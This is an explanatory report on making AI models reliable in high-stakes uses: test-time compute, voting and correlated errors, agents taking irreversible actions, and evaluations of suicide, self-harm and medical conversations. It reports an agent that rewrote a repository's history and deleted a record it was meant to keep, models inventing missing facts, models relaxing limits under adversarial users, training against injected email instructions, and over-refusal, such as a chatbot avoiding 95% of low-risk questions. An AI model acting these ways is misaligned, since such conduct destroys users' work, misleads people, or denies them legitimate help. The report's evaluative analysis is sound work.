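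Training a model to be cautious can also teach it to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI guarded against this by rewarding the defending models only when they both resisted the attack and completed their original task. A model that ignored every email would resist instructions planted in emails, but it would get no reward when the task was to summarize them. OpenAI reports that the training left general abilities intact and did not make GPT-5.6 refuse more legitimate requests. According to its system card, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones. So training can make a model more cautious without making it refuse more harmless requests, at least when the training penalizes both kinds of mistake.

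The gamble-trained models showed no significant loss on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. This suggests that they kept their general knowledge, but the test doesn't measure whether a model has become too cautious to be useful. To find that out, developers have to check whether it refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For example, if they have trained a model to be careful about overdoses, they should check that it will still tell a parent the normal dose of a child's painkiller.

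## Does extra computation make important answers more reliable?

Training changes how a model handles every request, but an operator can also have the system do more work on a particular request. The model can reason longer before it answers, or it can answer several times and a program can select the most common result. A separate checker, such as another model, a drug database or a set of software tests, can examine the answer before the user sees it. The system can also send the request to a stronger model, as OpenAI does with some conversations in which the user seems distressed.

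The extra cost is modest if only a few requests incur it, as with Gooen's safety tax. Suppose 1% of requests go to a process that costs 20 times as much, such as five attempts by a model that is four times as expensive. The total cost then rises by 19% (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19).

False alarms add to the cost. If 1% of requests are high-stakes and the detector performs as well as the activation probe did (43% recall at a 1% false positive rate), it flags 1.42% of requests and raises the total cost by 27%. In the earlier example of a million requests, halving the error rate on flagged requests would prevent 107,500 of the 549,500 units of expected harm, or about a fifth. That would probably be worth paying for, but only if the extra computation does halve the error rate.

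### Longer reasoning

Many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied this setting in eight models on tests of mathematics, science and programming. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks for agents working at a command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort. At extra-high effort it solved 73, including five it had failed at high effort, but it failed eight that it had previously solved.

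The agents attempted each task only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that such reversals happen about as often as expected by chance. So the higher setting may not have made any particular task harder. But someone who runs an important task only once can't assume that the higher setting will succeed wherever the lower one would have.

Agents checked their own work more at higher effort, but this didn't always help. In a task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort than at a lower setting. The maximum-effort run also rewrote the repository's history and removed a record it was supposed to preserve, while the lower-effort run passed.

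The benefit also depends on the model. On 200 questions about physical mechanisms in *CaveBench* (2026), higher reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. Reasoning also takes time, which matters in an emergency. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), the share of answers that arrived within 10 seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort, and decisions at high effort were not detectably better than those at medium effort.

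### Reasoning and the decision to answer

Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on whether more reasoning helps a system know when to abstain. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, found that it does. They gave 30 hard problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to two open-weight reasoning models, R1-32B and s1-32B. They fixed the length of the reasoning at between 500 and 8,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model began to end its reasoning early. A program then submitted the answer only if the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens, was above a threshold of 0%, 50% or 95%.

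With more reasoning, R1-32B solved more problems and its average confidence in its correct answers rose. More correct answers therefore met the 95% confidence threshold, although the accuracy of the submitted answers sometimes fell as their number grew. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, both models scored much higher by submitting only answers that met this threshold than by answering everything.

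Jurayj and colleagues also defined a high-stakes version in which a wrong answer loses 20 points, so the model should answer only if it is at least 95% sure. Thirty problems are too few to test this well. A system that answered 20 of them and got one wrong would score 19 − 20 = −1, which is worse than answering none.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including many that nobody could answer as written. In one example, the owner of a dog prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

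Two reasoning models correctly abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models that developers had trained further to make them. Raising the reasoning limit of one of them, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but it correctly abstained about as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

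Both results can hold because the two studies tested different decisions. Jurayj and colleagues used only problems that have answers, so more reasoning could find them, and a program decided whether to submit each answer. In Kirichenko and colleagues' study, reasoning could not supply the dog's weight, and the model itself had to point out that it was missing. Training that rewards only correct final answers gives a model little practice at this. Extra reasoning can therefore improve a model's confidence signal and still make the model more likely to answer when it shouldn't. In *UtilityBench*, turning reasoning on similarly led to more correct answers but fewer correct refusals.

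A confidence threshold might not catch the missing weight in the dog example either, because a model that has assumed the dog weighs 20 kilograms may be very sure that the dose is 100 milligrams. Neither study tested a threshold on questions with missing information.

More recent work suggests that models often notice that information is missing but answer anyway. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), asking for longer reasoning lowered the share of indeterminate questions that the model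 recognized as indeterminate from 77.1% to 62.1%, with almost no effect on ordinary questions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with a reward that penalizes further reasoning after the model has worked out whether a request lacks information needed to answer it. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer. An operator could try something similar without training by using a separate query to ask whether anything is missing from a request. Separate queries improved decisions about when to answer in the earlier payoff experiments.

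The same researchers gave some of the questions to people and paid a larger bonus for certain ones. People took slightly longer on those questions than on ones with no stated bonus, whereas the models in the exam experiments barely responded to a question's value.

### Voting and shared errors

Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong and its errors are independent, so that failing on one attempt makes it no more likely to fail on the next. A majority of three attempts is wrong only if at least two of them fail, which happens with probability

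$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

A majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. But a model's errors usually aren't independent. It may have learned a false fact, or misread an ambiguous question the same way each time. If it gets 5% of questions wrong on every attempt, no number of votes can bring its error rate below 5%. The table compares independent errors with a case in which half the errors are of this kind and the rest are random:

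| Attempts | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if half the errors recur every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Going from three attempts to five takes two-thirds more computation and helps little in the second case. Voting can even increase errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. An operator who treats agreement as a sign of confidence would also trust a recurring mistake more than a random one, because all five attempts produce it.

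The value of voting therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, measured this in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family by giving each model the same question at least 30 times. They divided its error into bias, the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. Combining $E$ answers leaves

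$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

Combining up to 32 answers from o4-mini to graduate-level science questions reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as predicted, and did not change the bias. If the share of error that comes from variance, called "error-incoherence," is 60%, combining ten answers removes 54% of the error, compared with only 18% if the share is 20%.

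Larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more coherent in every model except Sonnet 4. But when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on a question, its errors were much less coherent, though its accuracy was about the same. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a good reason to try again, since another attempt is more likely to give a different answer.

A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the study's experiments don't settle its conclusion about longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take longer tend to be harder, but their comparison of long and short attempts at the same question avoids that problem. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that incoherence is a share of error, not an amount, so a model that hardly ever fails could still be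 highly incoherent. That is a good objection to using the measure to judge how dangerous a model is, but the share is the useful number for deciding whether to combine answers.

### Different models and outside checks

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them may not prevent shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the vote's lower accuracy may come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

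*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, and more agreement between more accurate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A second model is therefore most useful when tests on similar cases show that it fails on different questions from the first. The fact that a different company made it is little evidence that it does.

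An outside check helps when it brings information the model lacks. Software tests can show that a program crashes, and a drug database can show that a dose is ten times too high, however sure the model was. In one experiment, He and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming tasks and found that raising its thinking budget from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens made no consistent difference. Giving it more attempts helped a lot: it solved 14% of the tasks in a single attempt and 37% at least once in eight attempts. But an operator needs a check that can pick out a successful attempt to benefit from the extra ones.

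An imperfect check limits what more attempts can achieve, a point that *Give Up to Get More* (2026) credits to research from 2024. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, and a checker accepts every right answer along with 5% of the wrong ones. If the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 83\%$$

of the time, and raising the maximum number of attempts doesn't change that. On a harder question, where each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, the figure falls to 29%. Persistence is risky on hard questions because it gives the checker many more chances to make a mistake. A system that stops after a few rejected attempts and hands the case to a person avoids some of that risk.

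### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when errors are close to random and each step has a clear right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for such a case, which solved the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counted as failure.

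The system asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the chance of finishing $s$ steps with a required lead of $k$ votes is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

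With an error rate of one in 1,000, taking a single vote per step would produce about a thousand errors over the puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead at each step gives a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task with far more steps wouldn't need many more votes at each one.

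The system also discarded badly formatted answers and those that reached 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such steps were more common than they would be if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

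The system made no errors in the full run, which is impressive for a small model, but the task suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues put the correct strategy in every prompt, and a mistake in it would have affected every vote. The puzzle can also be solved with a few lines of ordinary code. Few high-stakes tasks consist of such small, checkable steps. A pharmacy might be able to split a prescription check into separate questions about the dose, allergies and each possible interaction, but someone would still have to make sure the list was complete.

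### Actions that can be taken only once

In discussing their own results, Hägele and colleagues note that combining attempts is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because it usually can't return to the starting point. A system can generate five answers and discard four, wasting only computation, but it can't do the same with bank transfers.

Agents can vote on a plan instead. The system generates the exact command several times, compares the proposals and runs only the one with the most votes. It can also require more than a majority, such as unanimity, before doing something irreversible. With independent 10% errors, three attempts would all propose a wrong deletion only 0.1% of the time. They would fail to agree on a correct deletion 27% of the time, and a person would then have to decide. Involving a person that often may be reasonable for deleting a production database, but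 not for deleting a temporary file.

This vote is also less reliable when the attempts share an error. If an outdated note says that a backup exists, the model may read the note and recommend deletion on every attempt. Looking for the backup would help more than another ten votes. The situation can also change after the vote, so a plan with several irreversible steps needs a new check before each one.

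### Spending by the cost of an error

Most research on how to allocate computation tries to raise average accuracy. For example, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that resolves easy questions early and saves computation for hard ones. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports gains of 3 to 6 percentage points over giving every question the same amount of computation.

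Few studies allocate computation by how much harm an error would do. The most direct test comes from He and colleagues, whose rule gives extra computation to the tasks with the highest $w\Delta$, where $w$ is the harm a failure would do and $\Delta$ is how much the extra computation raises the chance of success. If an error would do 100 units of harm and extra computation lowers its probability from 5% to 4%, expected harm falls by 1 unit. If another error would do only 10 units of harm but its probability falls from 50% to 20%, expected harm falls by 3 units, so the rule puts the less serious task first.

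In practice they could not predict $\Delta$ before a task began, so they ranked tasks by predicted consequences alone. They took the recorded results of 16 AI systems on the 300 bug reports described earlier, treated the four weakest systems as the cheap option and the four strongest as the expensive one, and sent a quarter of the tasks to the expensive group:

| How they chose the tasks | High-consequence tasks solved | All tasks solved |
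|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| By predicted difficulty | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| By actual difficulty | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| By predicted consequences | 51.1% | 18.4% |

Systems solved over two and a half times as many high-consequence tasks when extra computation went to tasks chosen by their consequences rather than at random. Both methods cost the same and had almost the same overall accuracy, but choosing by consequences moved successes from less serious tasks to more serious ones. Choosing the tasks that had proved hardest was the worst strategy, because even the strongest systems failed on most of them.

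He and colleagues report a 21.8% reduction in cost-weighted error relative to choosing the hardest tasks. Compared with random choice, the reduction is about 9%. This reduction is small partly because they counted a high-consequence failure as only twice as bad as a medium one. If it counts as five times as bad, the reduction is about 19%. In a second experiment, they used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the chosen tasks eight attempts and the others one. This reduced cost-weighted error by about 10% compared with random choice.

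The advantage disappeared in some other subjects. On financial questions the expensive model was no better than the cheap one, so it didn't matter which questions it received. On mathematics problems extra computation helped most with the hard ones, and choosing by difficulty worked better than choosing by consequences until the most serious errors cost somewhere between 10 and 30 times as much as the least serious. In a live test on a mixture of financial and mathematics questions, choosing by difficulty reduced cost-weighted error by 33% compared with random choice, and choosing by consequences reduced it by 19%. An operator therefore has to test whether the expensive process helps with the high-stakes requests.

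A cheaper strategy is to start at the lowest effort and move to the highest only when a check finds that the answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues found that this matched or beat always using the highest effort on every model and benchmark they tested, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. It suits programming, where tests reveal many failures, but is much less suitable for a question about a drug dose, where no check may catch a plausible wrong answer. For such questions, it makes more sense to choose the high-effort process before the model answers.

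How serious an error is also depends on who is using the system. He et al. asked two models to rate the same 100 bugs as if they were in a hobby project, an internal business tool, a payment service or an industrial control system. Of the 25 bugs that most deserved extra computation in the hobby project, only 36% or 52%, depending on the model, were also in the top 25 for the control system. The company deploying a model usually knows which setting applies and could specify it, so that the system doesn't have to infer it from each request.

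## How reliable are models in conversations about suicide and self-harm?

A tiny share of chatbot conversations are about suicide, but a bad reply in one can contribute to a death. OpenAI has written guidelines for these conversations, trained its models to handle them, sent some of them to different models and measured the results. This work is therefore the fullest test so far of whether a developer can make a model more reliable in one rare, high-stakes kind of conversation without making it worse at everything else.

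A model can fail a suicidal person by giving dangerous information or by missing a hint that they are in danger. It can also fail people who are in no danger. A nurse with a professional question may get a refusal, and someone grieving for a friend may get a hotline number when they wanted to talk.

### How common are these conversations?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is the rate of 500 in a million used in the earlier base-rate calculation. These two figures can't be used to work out how many such messages a person sends, because the figure for users counts only explicit signs and the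 figure for messages also counts implicit ones.

Both estimates depend on a detector. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would report a rate of 0.05% even if nobody had mentioned suicide. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot, and that it may revise them substantially as its methods improve. The estimates are good enough to show that these conversations are a small percentage of the total but involve a great many people.

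### Guidelines, clinicians and routing

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how a model should and shouldn't respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions and policies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the research, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the safety of responses from different models. OpenAI then post-trained the model and measured its behavior again.

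The same guides help train and grade the model. This makes training efficient, but a model can raise its score by learning a guide even if the guide is wrong. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this.

OpenAI also uses routing, in which a system moves a conversation to a different model when it detects signs of acute distress. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, the company announced in September 2025 that it was beginning to route some conversations to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI. A false alarm does little harm, though the user may wait longer for an answer.

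### What improved in October 2025

OpenAI published three results for suicide and self-harm, each with its own way of measuring and its own comparison:

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real traffic | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% fewer undesired responses |
| Clinicians' ratings of hard conversations (n = 630) | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired responses |
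| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | Compliance up from 77% to 91% |

The three results are closer to each other than they look, because a rise in compliance from 77% to 91% means that failures fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. Human raters, an automated grader and real traffic all show a large improvement, which is encouraging, but all three depend to some extent on OpenAI's view of what a good response is.

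None of the results gives the failure rate in ordinary use. The 9% comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong. The 65% is a relative change, so undesired responses could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. Among 500 serious messages, a 3.5% rate would mean about 18 undesired responses, and a 0.35% rate about two.

The traffic estimate is also limited because OpenAI can count a bad response only if it finds the conversation. The model is probably also more likely to miss the danger in conversations that a detector misses, so the estimate is least informative about people who only hint at what they are feeling. It also doesn't show which change helped, because OpenAI was introducing other safeguards around the same time as the new model.

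Clinicians reviewing the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. Suppose each response has one correct verdict and every clinician independently reaches it with probability $a$. Two clinicians then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 71% to 77% would mean that $a$ is between 82% and 87%. A single clinician would then approve of even a perfect model's responses only about 85% of the time, so a score in the nineties measures how well a model follows a particular standard rather than how close it is to perfect care.

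This problem affects comparisons between models less. Random disagreement among raters makes two models look more alike, so the advantage over GPT-4o is probably real and may be larger than 52%. But some of the disagreement may not be random. One clinician might want a hotline number in the first reply while another might want to ask what happened first, and more careful rating wouldn't settle who is right.

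### Danger that emerges over many messages

Someone who asks for help writing something for their family may be preparing a wedding speech or a suicide note. The request alone doesn't show which, but something they wrote an hour or a week earlier might. A model that judges each message separately will miss this, and a model that starts out careful can become less so over a long conversation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, which reports that the course of a conversation makes models worse at detecting suicidal thoughts relative to clinicians.

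OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes. The company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another. A separate model writes these notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

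OpenAI reports that safe-response performance improved by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests spread over several conversations, it improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preference between responses with and without the notes.

These relative gains don't give the remaining failure rate either. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% safe responses, which leaves 10% of the test conversations going wrong, or from 20% to 30%, which leaves 70%. But the share of safe responses can't have ended above 100%, so if it rose by half, it can't have started above 67%. ChatGPT must therefore have failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests before the update and, by the same reasoning, at least 28% of the tests across conversations.

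That is surprising, because seven months earlier OpenAI had estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations, including ones it had selected as likely to fail. The difference is probably due to what the tests covered. The chart OpenAI published in October covered long conversations in which the user asks for harmful instructions, whereas the tests in May covered danger that becomes clear only gradually. A model that very reliably refuses open requests for harmful instructions can still miss this danger when the user makes no such request.

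GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved on these harder cases. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It ran the tests with and without safety context from other conversations, and reports significant gains on every set. It also found Astra less likely than earlier models to add excessive or judgmental caveats, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from caution alone. In separate tests of OpenAI's standards for users under 18, Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm.

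However, some of Astra's gain on OpenAI's hard test sets may be an artifact of how the cases were chosen. OpenAI builds its main hard sets around real cases that existing models handled badly. Some of those failures were presumably due to chance, so a new model would do somewhat better on the same cases even if it were no better overall.

### Claude with and without instructions

Anthropic publishes absolute rates, which makes its models' weaknesses easier to see. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two kinds of test for suicide and self-harm. In one, the model receives a single message that may indicate risk. In the other, an older Claude model plays a user over a whole conversation, following a persona, goals and tactics that policy experts wrote. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

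Anthropic ran both tests with and without a system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. The table gives the percentage of acceptable results. The system prompt for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, includes safety instructions.

| Model | Single message, no system prompt | Whole conversation, no system prompt | Whole conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
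| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3 | 60 (± 14) | 94 (± 7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3 | 69 (± 9) | 90 (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 63 (± 10) | 90 (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3 | 58 (± 14) | 100 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7 | 54 (± 14) | not offered there |

The models do much worse over a whole conversation than an accumulation of small errors would explain. If Fable 5.1 failed independently on 0.7% of messages, it would get through 20 messages without a failure about 87% of the time, not 60%. The conversations are harder partly because the simulated user may be trying to steer the model toward a harmful response. Anthropic's reviewers also noticed, across several kinds of harmful request, that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

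The claude.ai system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures from 40% of conversations to 6%. But companies that build their own products on Claude write their own system prompts, and a company that sells a homework helper may not think to mention suicide. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the results don't reflect all the protections users have.

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. If they are 95% confidence intervals, Fable 5.1 was tested on only about 50 conversations in each setting. Fable 5's perfect score on claude.ai is also limited evidence of reliability, because a model that fails 5% of the time would have about a 1 in 13 chance of handling 50 conversations without a failure.

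More capable models aren't automatically better at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in some of these conversations, and largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Three months later, Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, but its overall result was about the same. These results predate the release of Anthropic's newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

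### What outside researchers found

The broadest independent comparison, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), found better results. It tested 33 models from 14 providers in 125 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting. GPT-4o played 200 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients were suicidal or harming themselves, others faced domestic violence or misused drugs or alcohol, and some were at no particular risk. GPT-4o also graded the transcripts, and its grades matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items checked.

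Scores on a combined measure of how models handled risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100. Almost every model did well on basic clinical judgment, where the average was 99.8. The differences came mostly from what Vowels and colleagues call risk exploration, which includes finding out how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. The average there was 79.9, and the worst configuration scored 22.1. Even some of the weaker models were good at supportive conversation, so a model can sound caring without asking whether someone is in immediate danger.

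Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined risk score on *K-Bench*, 96.1, but without a system prompt it passed only 58% of the conversations in Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because *K-Bench* scores many separate items. One dangerous reply may lower a model's score there by only a few points, while in Anthropic's test it fails the whole conversation. The invented patients in *K-Bench* also aren't designed to steer the model toward harm, although they disclose their problems gradually. Anthropic's stricter scoring is more informative for someone deciding whether a chatbot is safe, because good replies don't make up for one that endangers the user.

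In *K-Bench*, raising a model's reasoning setting improved its combined risk score in 9 matched comparisons and lowered it in 21. The average change was −0.58 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about GPT-5-thinking, because OpenAI routed users to a different model rather than raising the same model's reasoning setting. But it suggests that if routing helps, the other model's training matters more than the extra reasoning.

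Adding a therapeutic prompt was no more dependable, raising the score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowering it in 37. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Micro gained 18 points, while the scores of most stronger models changed little. Anthropic's system prompt may have helped more because Anthropic tuned it for its own models and those models had much more room to improve on the test.

Vowels and colleagues checked that their invented patients sounded realistic by comparing them with real users of a mental health chatbot. The real conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covered only invented patients who were not at risk and gives no direct evidence that the suicidal ones talked as suicidal people do. Twenty turns were also too few for some conversations to reach safety planning or a referral, and the scoring left out any steps a model hadn't reached.

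Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, are more critical of general-purpose models, but several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes a competing mental health chatbot called Ash. They asked Ash and three OpenAI models 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times, and recorded how often the models answered directly. Clinicians in an earlier study had rated how risky a direct answer would be:

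| Risk of answering | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0–14% | 0.2% |
| High | 34–79% | 0% |
| Medium | 62–69% | 18% |
| Low | 89–93% | 27% |
| Very low | 100% | 5% |

The OpenAI models broadly followed the clinicians' ratings, answering harmless questions and declining nearly all of the most dangerous ones. However, they often answered questions at the second-highest risk level. GPT-5.1 did so 79% of the time, compared with 34% for the older GPT-5. Ash was much safer on those questions, but it also avoided direct answers to 95% of the questions that clinicians considered least risky. Its safety came largely from being cautious at every risk level, which a targeted improvement should avoid.

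The paper's summary presents these direct-answer rates, 11% for Ash and 54% for GPT-5, as rates of enabling or harmful content. That is unfair to both systems, because the averages include harmless questions and one from a person who says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, who may need a direct answer.

Stamatis and colleagues also audited 20,000 real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share them, and found failures far rarer than on the test sets. A language model searched for signs of suicide or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the conversations it flagged that Ash's own safety classifier had not. They found no suicidal user who hadn't received crisis resources, but three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent had gone unanswered. The researchers call this a lower bound on failures, because clinicians would not have seen any case that both systems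 missed. The audit also checked only whether people received crisis resources, not whether the rest of the reply was good.

### Missed cases and unwanted help

Anthropic notes that users' intentions in these conversations are often ambiguous, so a cautious model will sometimes misjudge people who are in no danger. Fable 5.1's published refusal rates for harmless requests about suicide and self-harm are reassuringly low, at 0% without a system prompt and 0.45% on claude.ai. But these rates don't count answers that include an unwanted hotline number.

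Someone describing a suicide attempt they survived years ago may feel brushed off if a chatbot keeps giving them a hotline number. Ash handles this fairly well by having a classifier show crisis resources in a banner, separate from the chatbot's reply, so the conversation can continue normally if the danger is in the past. With a similar aim, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse only the unsafe part of a request and help with the rest.

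An operator would want to know that the danger is immediate before alerting another person, but clinicians often disagree about whether it is. In *K-Bench*, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, and many of their disagreements were over whether a risk was high or imminent. GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus 77.5% of the time. A general chatbot usually can't verify who or where its user is, so it may not be able to direct help to the right place even when its judgment is correct.

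OpenAI has taken different approaches for adults and teenagers to telling someone else that a user may be at risk. In September 2025 it said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. It also said that parents who linked their account to their teenager's would be able to get an alert when the system detected acute distress, as Axios reported. An alert could save a teenager whose parents didn't know anything was wrong. It could also lead another teenager to stop telling the chatbot anything, or inform a parent who is part of the problem.

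The safety notes also raise a privacy concern, because they may record something a person has told nobody else. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. If someone asks how to support a suicidal friend and the note attributes the suicidal thoughts to the person asking, ChatGPT may respond to that person more cautiously in later conversations, and they won't be able to see why. Deleting the notes sooner would limit that harm, but it would also discard warnings about people whose risk becomes clear only over weeks.

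## How reliable are models when they give medical advice?

A medical exam question usually supplies the relevant facts and has one right answer. Real patients often leave out the most important fact, and good advice usually consists of several steps, any of which may be wrong or missing. A model can therefore pass the exam and still give dangerous advice. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, describes a study of 21 models in which researchers revealed the facts of 29 published cases gradually, as in a real consultation. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but every one of them failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. That list matters most early on, when doctors have little information and use it to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out first.

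### Average answers and worst answers

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations instead of exam questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote criteria for a good answer to each conversation, about 48,000 in all. An answer gains points for the criteria it meets and can lose points for harmful or mistaken content. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

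An average score can hide an occasional terrible answer, so HealthBench also has a worst-of-k measure. The model answers each question $k$ times, only the lowest score counts, and the test averages those lowest scores over all the questions. Suppose model A scores 70 every time, while model B scores 80 on 95% of its answers and 0 on the other 5%, at random. B's lowest score is 80 only if all $k$ answers are good, which has a probability of $0.95^k$:

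| | Average answer | Worst of 4 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 76 | 65 | 35 |

B looks better on average but much worse on the other measure. If 16 patients ask B the same question, there is a 56% chance that at least one gets the terrible answer. A single patient shouldn't expect a quality of 35 from B, though, because each patient sees only one answer.

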